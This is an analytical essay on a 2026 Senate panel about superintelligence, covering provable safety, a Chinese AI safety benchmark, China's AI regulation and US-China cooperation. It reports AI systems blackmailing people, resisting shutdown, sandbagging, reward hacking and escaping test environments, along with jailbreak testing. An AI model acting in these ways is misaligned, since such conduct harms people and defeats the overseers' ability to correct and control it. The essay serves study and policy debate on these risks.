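This program always stops and never releases more than 10 units, and Gödel's and Turing's results don't prevent us from proving it. After the second line, n is at most 10. Each pass through the loop releases one unit and lowers n by one, and the loop ends when n is no longer above zero, so there can be at most 10 passes. This proof covers every value of n, whereas testing the pump with a million values would leave others unchecked.

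Because of Turing's result, a compiler, which translates code into a form that a machine can run, can't detect every error in every program. Many compilers therefore reject any code that they can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) uses these checks as an example of how designers can turn an impossibility result into a design rule. The same approach could work for AI, since nobody would need to judge every conceivable system if people agreed to run only those that come with a proof.

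That was Tegmark's own proposal, which nobody mentioned at the panel. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called mathematical proof the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AI at the human level or above. In their plan, AI would discover a useful method and rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code obeys rules written by people. Computer chips would run only code that has such a proof. The AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one; one proof-checking program is only 300 lines long. They cited seL4, the core of an operating system, as real software whose properties people have already proved, though with "gargantuan effort".

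Tegmark and Omohundro also cited Gödel, but they used his completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every situation the assumptions allow. They reasoned that because real computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a sufficiently clever AI may find. They treat a missing proof as a reason not to switch the machine on, whereas Zeng treats the limits of proof as a reason to accept less than certainty.

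Their plan has more serious problems than the limits Gödel and Turing proved. They conceded that the insides of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily, and expected the systems people finally deploy to be mostly not neural networks. Moving from language models to those systems would require either AI that can explain its own methods, which might come too late, or great progress in reading the insides of neural networks. In 2023 they called the rate of that progress "quite remarkable". On the panel Tegmark said that he had "painfully" stopped working in the field, because people are much closer to building something they could lose control over than to understanding it. His change of mind supports Zeng's doubts about provably safe AI better than Gödel's work does.

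Someone also has to decide what to prove. A proof about the code can show that the pump program will never exceed 10 units, but it can't show that 10 units is a safe dose or that the nurse typed the right number. *Provably safe systems* recommends starting with rules that are easy to state, such as keeping intruders out of a computer, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects similar objections to provable safety. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for instance, points out that a proof about a machine in the physical world depends on current physics and might no longer apply when physicists revise their theories. AI has become far better at writing proofs since 2023, but people still have to say precisely what a safe outcome is.

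Zeng's practical advice to "maximize the level of safety" instead of waiting for perfection is still sound despite all this. It also fits the statement he signed, which requires a scientific consensus, not a mathematical proof. But a company could use his argument to excuse a system with no safety guarantees at all, by claiming that Gödel's theorems make them impossible.

### AI as a mirror

Zeng then responded to the blackmail experiment, in which the AI had used a human weakness against a human. He said this behavior was "not really from AI". His institute had found 94 classes of AI safety threat, he said, each with a counterpart in human society, because AI learns bad behavior from human data and reproduces it. He concluded that "AI is a mirror" and predicted that it could eventually show every kind of harmful human behavior.

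The 94 classes come from a paper of February 2026, on which Zeng is one of the two corresponding authors. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, divide AI safety into three layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Harmful content (30), risky behavior by AI agents (5) | 35 |
| Extended | Science, robots, social behavior, the environment, catastrophic risks (7 each) | 35 |
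| Industrial | Eight sectors, such as finance and health care (3 each) | 24 |

Zeng's team designed these classes, although he spoke of finding them. They took some from earlier research and added others, and a different team could have ended up with 50 or 200.

The team tested 22 models, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. In most tests, the model receives a prompt that invites bad behavior, another AI judges the answer, and the score is the share of answers that break the rules. In some tests the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions, for example by asking it to play a character who has none. To test for behavior that a model might hide, such as pretending to be less capable than it is, they compared its answers in a neutral setting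 with its answers under pressure.

| Test | Lowest rate of unsafe answers | Highest rate of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, direct request | 0% (three models) | 12% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Harmful content, with jailbreaks | 0.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 45% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Social behavior, such as deception and bluffing | 22% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 66% (GLM-4.7) |
| Dangerous instructions to robots | 9% (GPT-5.2) | 69% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
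| Catastrophic and existential risks | 12% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 68% (Doubao-Seed-1.8) |

Developers have evidently learned to stop models from writing hate speech or bomb recipes on request, but have done much less about the newer dangers. No model was safe in every area. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did best on catastrophic risks and worst with robots. Some of the results support Zeng's point about handing over decisions. In tests of whether a model encourages people to depend on it and stop thinking for themselves, 17 of the 22 models gave unsafe answers more than 80% of the time.

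The catastrophic-risk tests are questions about imagined scenarios, so a high score for "self-replication" means that a model gave a worrying answer, not that it can copy itself. The social tests have about 20 of the team's own cases for each type of behavior, so a single answer can move a score by five points. GPT-4o, which judged many of the answers, was also one of the models under test. Two tests of nearly the same thing can give opposite results. GPT-5.2 failed every test of whether it would obey a human order to stop, yet it had a perfect score in the tests for power-seeking, which include resisting shutdown. A model's behavior in such tests clearly depends heavily on how the researchers set up the scenario.

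None of the results are evidence for or against the idea that AI is a mirror, because Tong and colleagues measured how often models misbehave, not where they learned it. The main text of the paper never matches the 94 classes with human counterparts. Many have obvious ones, such as fraud, harassment and bluffing. People invented all three long before AI, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about them. Other classes fit badly. One concerns systems that fail because the world has changed since their training, and another includes the energy and water that AI consumes in data centers, which is not a habit that models picked up from human writing.

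The class that fits Zeng's explanation least well is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Systems that have never seen a human example do this too. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The AI circled endlessly in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it outscored human players. In the 1990s the computer scientist Karl Sims used simulated evolution to breed virtual creatures that could move quickly, and some of them grew tall and fell over. Tong and colleagues themselves trace such problems to incomplete goals and uncertain surroundings, which is a different explanation from Zeng's. Zeng's own research should make him open to it, since his slides present neural networks that find their structure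 through simulated evolution.

Zeng could answer that people game targets too, as when a school teaches to the test. That is true, and it supports the claim that every AI vice has a human counterpart. But it doesn't show that AI learned the vice from people, because the same kind of reward can lead people and AI to the same trick independently. The difference matters for AI safety. Better data and better people would cure bad behavior that came only from human data. But if some of it comes from pursuing a badly chosen goal, an AI that had learned only from good people could still resist being switched off. The blackmail experiment may well show both causes, with a method taken from human stories and a motive that Omohundro predicted for almost any goal.

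### Ants, altruism and Wang Yangming

Sanders then read out Zeng's remark that a future superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants, and asked what it meant. Zeng has used the image for years. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of extinction from AI, traces a version of it to a March 2024 interview. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* describes a lecture in which he used ants to criticize people for putting humans at the center of everything. He asks why a superintelligence should treat humans any better if humans can't treat other forms of life with kindness.

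Krueger had just said that humans have driven many other species extinct, usually without hating them, because the animals' habitat was in the way of human projects. Krueger thought humans would most likely go extinct in the same way if they built superintelligence with anything like present technology. Zeng said that he "respectfully" disagreed. He argued that people's treatment of animals reflects their current values, which can improve. A kinder humanity, he said, could teach AI to be "super altruistic", with compassion, empathy and moral intuition that extend to weaker beings. Humans, AI and animals could then live together in a "symbiotic society".

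To explain what such an AI would need, Zeng turned to Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher and official who lived from 1472 to 1529. Wang taught the unity of knowledge and action, meaning that people who don't do what they claim to know is right don't really know it yet. He summed up his teaching in four lines, which Zeng applied to AI. The first says that the mind in its original state has neither good nor evil, which Zeng compared to an AI before training. In the second, good and evil appear when intentions begin to move, or, for AI, with human data. The third is about knowing good and evil, which Zeng said is "truly hard" for current AI because it has no real understanding. (The transcript has "no good and no evil" here, but he evidently said "know".) The last is to do good and remove evil, which he called the "ultimate challenge" for superintelligence.

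The comparison shows why Zeng does not expect present methods to work. For Wang, people are born able to tell good from evil. An AI trained on human text lacks this inborn ability, and in Zeng's view it only processes information about morality. In the China Daily interview he said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers they rate highly, will probably fail for superintelligence. He wants AI to develop moral intuition "on its own" instead of just following rules from outside.

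Zeng's argument is weakest here. An AI that works out its own morality may reach conclusions that people dislike, and the more independent its conscience is, the less anyone can correct it. Zeng told China Daily that superintelligence might turn out "super-malevolent", but he offered no way to tell a kind superintelligence from a malevolent one before it is too late. A malevolent AI would have good reason to act kindly while people were watching. His plan for human kindness to make AI kind also works only if AI takes its values from human conduct, and Krueger feared systems that acquire some other goal in training and pursue it regardless.

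Time is also a problem. In his Security Council briefing, which MIRI quotes, Zeng said that giving superintelligence practical reasons to protect humans "may take decades". On the panel, Krueger guessed that superintelligence might be about five years away and said he would be surprised if it took 20. Humanity has improved its treatment of animals much more slowly than that.

Krueger raised none of these objections when given the chance to reply. He agreed that the future with AI could be "really great" and that disaster was not certain, though it was probable on the present course. He said people needed more time, both to solve the technical problems and to decide how anyone would earn a living if AI could do every job. Tegmark wanted AI tools that cure diseases and stay under human control, with no attempt to build a successor. So the signatories of the 2025 statement don't all want the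 same thing after the prohibition. Zeng hopes the prohibition will end one day with a benevolent superintelligence, while Tegmark would rather that people never put themselves at the mercy of one.

### The odds

| Speaker | Chance of catastrophe | On what assumption | What he proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | "a lot higher than 20%" | Development without regulation | Safety standards and controllable tools |
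| Krueger | Above 50% | Nobody does anything | More time, and an international effort to stop the race |
| Zeng | No figure | None | No superintelligence until it is safe, then an altruistic one |
| Xue | No figure | None | Better international guardrails |

Tegmark said that warnings like Hinton's were "sugarcoating" the danger, citing a paper from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Krueger pointed out that Hinton's personal estimate of the risk is closer to 50%, and that Hinton lowers it out of respect for other experts who are less worried. Hinton and Tegmark therefore disagree less than their numbers suggest.

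Zeng agreed with the warnings but didn't estimate the risk as a number, and Sanders didn't ask him to. A number would also fit poorly with Zeng's thinking, since he believes the outcome depends on how people choose to live and what kind of AI they design. His disagreement with Krueger suggests he is the more hopeful of the two, but he is not relaxed about a technology he wants to prohibit for now.

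Sanders never asked Xue the question. Xue came closest to an assessment when he listed "the great uncertainty involved in AI risks" among the reasons governments have cooperated so poorly, which is compatible with almost any estimate. Other sources besides Broadband Breakfast credited him with more than this. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reported that the four "converged" on several points, including that current assessments may underestimate the risks. Tegmark and Krueger said that, but Xue did not. MIRI's memo lists him among Chinese scientists who have spoken of the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but it quotes him only on fragmented international efforts.

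The Tsinghua report is the most interesting of the three because it came from Xue's own institute. He was apparently content for his staff to describe him as someone who thinks the danger may be greater than most assessments suggest. In July 2026 he spoke more directly about loss of control, which also suggests he holds this view.

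## How did they describe China's regulation of AI, and how accurate were they?

Xue's outline of Chinese AI regulation was accurate but incomplete. The rules do come in layers, regulators add to them often, and punishment usually starts mild. But he didn't tell Sanders that the same rules control political speech, or that no binding rule appears to require Chinese developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks. Zeng answered Sanders' question about children better than Xue had by citing a new regulation on AI companions, although he got the number of ministries behind it wrong.

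### Agile governance

Xue told Sanders that China was trying to balance innovation and safety in "an agile and adaptive way". He said that under agile governance, regulators act quickly and accept "some holes here and there", which they can fix later. In his account, government and companies also look for risks together instead of trying to outwit each other, and regulators avoid heavy punishment when a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

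Published versions of that last point differ. In Pekingnology's transcript, Xue wants to avoid heavy punishment "when it may not work", which hardly any regulator would dispute. The text from Xue's own institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, has "when nudge may work", which means holding back even where punishment would be effective. The institute's version is almost certainly right. The captions on the video from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders read "when not may work", which software might well write if it misheard "nudge", and an editor could then have changed that to the wording in Pekingnology's transcript.

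Agile governance is also the last of the eight principles that the national expert committee published in 2019. DigiChina's translation, *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), describes it as continually improving governance and studying the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". The principle does not mention working with companies or treating them leniently, so Xue's version goes well beyond the official one.

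Policy has since moved closer to Xue's version, most visibly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and recommends measures against them. A standards committee called TC260 writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The committee published the first version in September 2024 and has replaced it every September since. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes agile governance in one of its five principles and calls for regulation that runs alongside the technology. It also recommends "sandboxes", where companies can try out new products under supervision with some room for mistakes.

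Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, described the changes on state television, in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The first version focused on flaws in AI systems and their misuse, the second added effects on jobs and ethics, and the third turned to AI agents. Three versions in two years is quick for any government, so Xue's first point holds, at least for non-binding guidance.

### Adaptive governance, layer by layer

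Xue uses the term "adaptive governance" for building regulation in stages and learning from each one. He said that China had no ambition to govern all of AI "in a single stroke". This makes China's approach sound more deliberate than it was. According to a legal practice guide from Chambers, earlier plans considered a single comprehensive AI law, and the government later turned to using existing laws.

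| Layer | Who must follow it | What it asks for | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 principles | Nobody; addressed to everyone who develops or uses AI | Eight broad aims | None | Guidance only |
| Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information | Organizations that run networks or handle data | Secure systems, lawful use of data | Fines, up to 5% of a year's revenue for serious misuse of personal information | In force |
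| Rules for particular technologies | Mostly companies that offer AI services to the public | Control of content, labels, complaint systems, safety assessments | Warnings, suspension, mostly small fines | In force, with more in draft |
| Company commitments | Companies that sign | Voluntary safety practices | None | Renewed in July 2025 |

The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Some are more specific than their titles suggest. For example, developers should remove bias from data and algorithms, users should be able to withdraw permission to use their personal data, and AI systems should "gradually" become open to audit. Still, AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry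 in a database of AI policies, fairly calls them "aspirational".

Xue told Sanders that the foundational laws came "later". That is true of the laws on data security and personal information, both from 2021, but the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before the principles. The three laws affect AI companies because training and running a model involve a lot of data, but lawmakers did not write them mainly for AI. In October 2025, Singh reported in *Business Standard* that lawmakers were considering an AI provision for the Cybersecurity Law. The amended law took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening safety supervision, but sets no test that developers must pass.

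The third layer does most of the work. Its main parts, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes them, are these:

- Since March 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms must explain them to users and file details with the regulator.
- Since January 2023, providers of "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, must label the results and verify their users' identities.
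- Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies, has had duties on training data, harmful content and complaints. These are the "temporary measures" that Xue mentioned.
- In spring 2026, ten agencies told organizations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work.

Xue said that China updates such rules "from time to time". In practice it has mostly added new rules alongside the old ones. The measures on generative AI are still "interim" three years later, and companies that offer AI companions must now follow a new set of rules as well as all the earlier ones. This lets regulators respond quickly to each new product, but it leaves companies with overlapping duties.

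Xue was involved in the fourth layer. He told Sanders that "we" had organized the companies that signed the updated commitments in Shanghai. Those commitments followed earlier ones, including international promises made in Seoul in May 2024. Developers who signed the Seoul promises agreed to identify "red lines" for dangerous abilities and plan what to do if a model crossed one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). AI Frontiers found in 2025 that companies around the world had kept the Seoul promises inconsistently, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. Xue presented the Shanghai commitments as part of a system that regulates risk, but he gave no evidence that companies keep them.

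### What a company must do to offer a companion chatbot

On 10 April 2026, the Chinese government published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. They cover, for example, an app with an AI friend that has a personality, remembers its users and comforts them when they are sad. A chatbot that only answers factual questions or helps with office work is exempt, though the 2023 rules on generative AI still apply to it.

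Before the launch, according to Latham & Watkins, the company has to:

1. obtain its training data lawfully, clean and label it, and make sure it complies with "socialist core values";
2. prepare content filters, emergency plans, parental controls and a separate mode for minors;
3. have users agree to terms under which they give their age and a guardian or emergency contact;
4. assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC.

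The company may also need to file its algorithm. App stores have to check its assessment and filings before they list the app.

Once the app is running, the company must tell users that they are talking to AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind people who seem addicted how long they have been using the app. It must also let anyone leave at once, and the AI friend can't plead with them to stay. If a user expresses extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond calmly and encourage them to seek help. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. The company needs a new safety assessment when the app reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when new technology changes the service significantly.

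The penalties fit Xue's description of nudging well. Unless another law sets a penalty, officials start with a warning or public criticism and an order to fix the problem, and they can stop the app from registering new users in the meantime. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, which resembles Xue's exception for clear danger to the public. Losing the service would hurt a large technology company far more than a fine this small.

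### The exchange about children

Sanders asked Xue whether China worried about what social media, screen time and AI do to children's mental health. Xue said it had worried since the early days of the internet. He mentioned rules that keep online information safe for children, then moved on to fake news and "new regulations" to make information accurate and true. He may have meant the rules on labeling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. Labels are useful for identifying AI-generated pictures, but they don't show whether a picture is misleading. Xue finished by saying that governance always has to play "the catch-up game".

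Xue did not mention the human-like AI measures, which were less than three weeks old. Zeng did later, after Sanders had moved on to the lessons of history. He said "10 ministries" had jointly released them, and the video's captions have the same number, so this was not a transcriber's mistake. Five agencies released them: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. Zeng may have been thinking of the ethics review rules from the same spring, which came from ten agencies. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirmed that the measures took effect on 15 July, so no company had to follow them yet on the night of the panel.

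Zeng told Sanders that the measures keep companies from offering children "very close and anthropomorphic interactions". The ban is narrower. It only stops companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or virtual family member. Other human-like services are allowed, but children under 14 need a guardian's consent, and all minors must use the special mode, which has time limits and reminders that the AI isn't a real person. Parents can block specific characters and see a summary of their child's use. The CAC has also proposed applying the ban on virtual intimacy to "digital humans", or computer-generated people, according to GDN Online.

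Zeng offered the measures partly as a reply to the question "what about China?", and they are a good one. Shortly before, Sanders had asked Tegmark about AI companies' claim that laws to protect American children would make the US lose the race to China. Tegmark had answered with the story of a mother whose son killed himself after long conversations with an AI girlfriend. China had just banned such products for minors, so an American company can hardly cite Chinese competition as a reason to keep selling them to children.

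Chinese scholars disagree about how good the measures are. Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared an earlier draft with laws in New York and California. Xin says the American laws treat AI companionship as a personal choice and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while China recognizes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, are more critical. They find key terms unclear and object to using a single standard to decide who counts as vulnerable. They would also consider a person's mental state, since a depressed adult may need more protection from an AI partner than a cheerful teenager. The existing duty to respond to extreme emotions covers part of this problem, but only after the user is in distress.

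### Political control

Xue spoke of "AI risks" throughout, and Americans listening to him probably thought of accidents, crime and loss of control. Chinese regulators also mean risks to the security of the state. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which is why DigiChina's translation of the 2019 principles sometimes gives both.

The human-like AI measures show how closely the two are linked. They forbid chatbots to encourage suicide, and they also forbid content that harms "national honor" or incites the overthrow of the socialist system, China Daily reported. Other banned subjects include illegal religious activity and "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of the past that the Communist Party considers hostile. The 2023 measures on generative AI have similar bans. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* lists other countries' export controls among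 the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off China's supply of chips.

Xue's account leaves out censorship, so it gives too kind a picture of Chinese regulators' daily work. The omission isn't surprising, since he advises China's cabinet and was speaking in the US Capitol. The focus on censorship also matters for safety, because companies work hardest on what regulators check. Consistent with this, most models in the benchmark from Zeng's institute did much better at refusing harmful content than on catastrophic risks. Some American models showed a similar gap, so Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't seem to have closed the gap either.

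Supporters of China's approach can fairly reply that censorship has given regulators useful tools. Regulators already require assessments before launch and know which companies run which services. They could use the same system to require tests for dangerous abilities if the government decided to.

### Does anyone have to test frontier models?

So far it seems not to have decided that. The safety assessment for AI companions must cover training data, emergencies, protection of minors and complaints, among other things, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or resist being switched off. The ethics review rules could in principle cover such questions. They require expert review of certain high-risk work, which Latham & Watkins describe as work affecting people's behavior, emotions or health. But a committee's discussion of a project's ethics doesn't amount to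 laboratory testing of what a model can do.

Guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 go further. They call for developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report also says Chinese standards "allow" developers to commission outside safety assessments, which implies that these assessments are optional.

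*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* shows that the authorities understand the danger. It warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people may not be able to predict or control its progress. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks. But the framework is guidance, as CCTV News told viewers. Wen Yuheng said that regulators could still use it to judge companies.

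In September, Wang Zhiwei, an official from the CAC's own technical center, acknowledged the gap. He said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing urgently needed to be put in place to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. This is a much more serious problem than Xue suggested when he told Sanders that the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there".

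The rules also mainly cover services offered to the public. Latham & Watkins think the human-like AI measures probably exclude systems for internal use or research. This makes sense for companion apps, because the public can't become attached to a product that hasn't been released. But a frontier model could escape control inside the laboratory before its release. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

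### The case for China's approach, and the case against it

American regulation is not obviously stricter on this point. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. The scheme is voluntary and the order rejects compulsory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva. China also has a voluntary framework to build on, published by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. It calls for testing for extreme risks before release, and the two organizations have tested both Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers called this a significant step forward but judged such work far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain.

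There is also a decent argument for waiting. Testers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and a poor test written into law could reassure people about a dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that a strong evaluation system might let China improve frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. No regulator could examine them all in depth, but only the few most powerful would need the most demanding tests.

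Some Chinese experts would also say that catastrophic risk can wait. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that highly capable AI might escape human control, but made this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Ranking risks by how soon they are likely to happen is reasonable for most risks, but less so if one of them takes years to prepare for, as Krueger's account of the unsolved research problems suggests this one does.

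The more serious problem is that agile governance, like fixing machines after they fail, works only if people can repair their mistakes. They can usually repair the harm from a gap in a rule on fake news, but perhaps not from a gap in a rule on superintelligence. Xue makes an exception to mild punishment where there is "clear danger to public interest", but people disagree about extreme risks because the danger isn't clear yet. His method suits companion apps much better than the threat Sanders had invited him to discuss. A sensible compromise, which Xue's account doesn't rule out, would be to keep his method for most AI but require advance tests for the few models that might cause irreversible harm.

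A general AI law could include such a requirement. In March 2026 the head of China's legislature promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In May the State Council included plans to speed up comprehensive AI legislation in its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In August a senior Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into a broader law, which suggests it was still some way from having one.

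## What did they want the United States and China to do together, and what has come of it?

Xue wanted the two countries to stop describing AI as a race between them, to work together on safety, and to help the rest of the world catch up. Zeng wanted people to keep control of nuclear weapons, scientists to speak independently, and governments to act instead of agreeing to more statements. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Some of this is close to what the two men suggested, but the panel can't be credited with it, because the press had reported AI as a summit topic before the panel met.

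### Why international efforts are fragmented

When Sanders asked whether the world had come together on AI as it had on nuclear war and pandemics, Xue said that it had been trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He mentioned the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and reached Delhi in 2026, the UN's scientific panel, a UN dialogue planned for July, and various regional and bilateral initiatives. He called all these efforts "fragmented" and gave three reasons:

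1. The risks of AI are very uncertain, so people may not see them coming.
2. The technology changes much faster than governance does, which he called the "pacing problem".
3. Geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design guardrails together.

The third reason, rivalry, best explains the fragmentation, because the other two would slow a single world body as much as a dozen competing ones. China has since added another body. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing founded in July, started with 29 members, none of them a large Western democracy.

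The following months illustrated the pacing problem. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI safety, and their officials held them in late September. In between, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

### Xue's three proposals

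Xue first wanted to change what he called the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China. He said most leading companies come from those two countries, but a disruptive invention could change that, as it has in other industries. He thought the real race was a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable.

Xue is right that today's leaders could lose their position. But a race among companies puts the same pressure on safety whatever their nationality, and in July he said that only two countries can build frontier models. The proposal is also vague, since it asks people to talk differently but gives no way to tell when they have done enough. It still has merit, because a government that believes it is in a two-way race will tend to see every safety rule as helping its rival.

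Xue's second proposal, his most specific, was for "safe zones", subjects on which rivals can cooperate because both gain. He argued that AI safety is one because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He suggested working together on safety standards, technology and protocols. He gave no examples, but a shared standard might describe how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a protocol might specify who calls whom when a model escapes. He also didn't say which organizations would do the work or who would pay.

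Safe zones don't require either country to give up anything important, so governments may well accept them. For the same reason, the zones would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Xue had signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing it, but he didn't ask the two governments for one that evening.

His last proposal was to narrow the AI divide, the gap between the few countries and companies with powerful AI and everyone else. He said it would be "frightening" if a few had the most powerful tools and the rest had nothing, and that the United States and China should help other countries build up their abilities. He did not name a program or a sum of money.

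An incident that summer supports his worry. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help defending itself. The team used an open Chinese model instead. The usual counterargument is that a tool that helps defenders everywhere also helps attackers.

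So far, the divide has become another subject of rivalry. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organization, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this partly as a criticism of American chip export controls.

### Zeng's demands

Zeng made one demand that a government could clearly meet or fail to meet. He saw "no reason" to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, and he called this a world consensus. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Zeng was asking the two countries to honor something they had already accepted in principle.

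It would be hard for outsiders to check, though. Zeng had told Sanders earlier that AI now works too fast for people to spot a danger in time. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes the decision, but may not have enough time to judge whether the warning is real.

His second demand was that scientists keep "a very independent role" and tell the world the truth. He didn't say how to protect scientists who do that. Protection matters in both countries because governments and companies pay for most AI research.

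Finally, he said that consensus was no longer enough and that the world needed "concrete, implementable" measures that were technically feasible and acceptable to societies. This was his version of Wang Yangming's unity of knowledge and action. It's a fair complaint about a field that has produced many joint statements, several of which Zeng signed. But apart from the point about nuclear weapons, he named no measure for the two countries to take together.

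### Three versions of Xue's answer

Xue's proposals exist in three different versions. In the Pekingnology transcript, Xue says he wants to add to the answer to Sanders' question about "how to deal with the geopolitical situation". Sanders had asked a slightly different question, about what history teaches about how countries can face an existential crisis together.

In the text that Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance published on 13 May, Sanders asks a question that fits much better. He reminds Xue of once calling geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" and asks how China, the United States and other countries can cooperate on AI. Xue's three proposals follow, in the same order and often the same words as in the transcript.

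Most likely, Sanders' office sent Xue some questions in advance, and when Sanders didn't ask this one, Xue used his prepared answer elsewhere. The question quotes an earlier lecture by Xue, much as Sanders quoted Zeng's earlier remark about ants. The text also leaves out the exchange about children, which Sanders began with "if I could just jump in" and so may not have planned. The institute could instead have written the question afterwards to make the text read better, but that wouldn't explain why Xue referred during the panel to a question about geopolitics.

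Prepared answers are normal at public events, especially for someone speaking a second language, and the other three guests may also have received their questions early. Xue's preparation doesn't show that any official wrote or approved what he said, but it suggests that he had thought about these proposals beforehand, so it is reasonable to examine them closely.

He evidently didn't read them out word for word. The transcript includes the phrase "safe zones", but the text of 13 May mentions only areas of mutual interest. That text also has "protocols for emergencies" where the transcript has just "protocols".

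A news item that Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance had published a week earlier does use the term "safe zones". It also credits Xue with proposing mutual recognition of standards, interoperability protocols and shared systems for monitoring risks, none of which appear in the transcript. These ideas may come from Xue's notes or from his staff. Mutual recognition would be a big step, because American regulators might have to accept Chinese safety test results.

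### Can rivals cooperate without trust?

Tegmark answered the objection that the United States and China distrust each other too much to cooperate. He said that Reagan and Gorbachev had no deep trust either when they discussed nuclear disarmament. Each side knew that attacking the other would be suicide, and each knew that the other knew it. Tegmark expected a similar shared understanding once national security officials understand that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. Neither government wants to be overthrown, so both would have a reason not to build it and to stop anyone else from building it.

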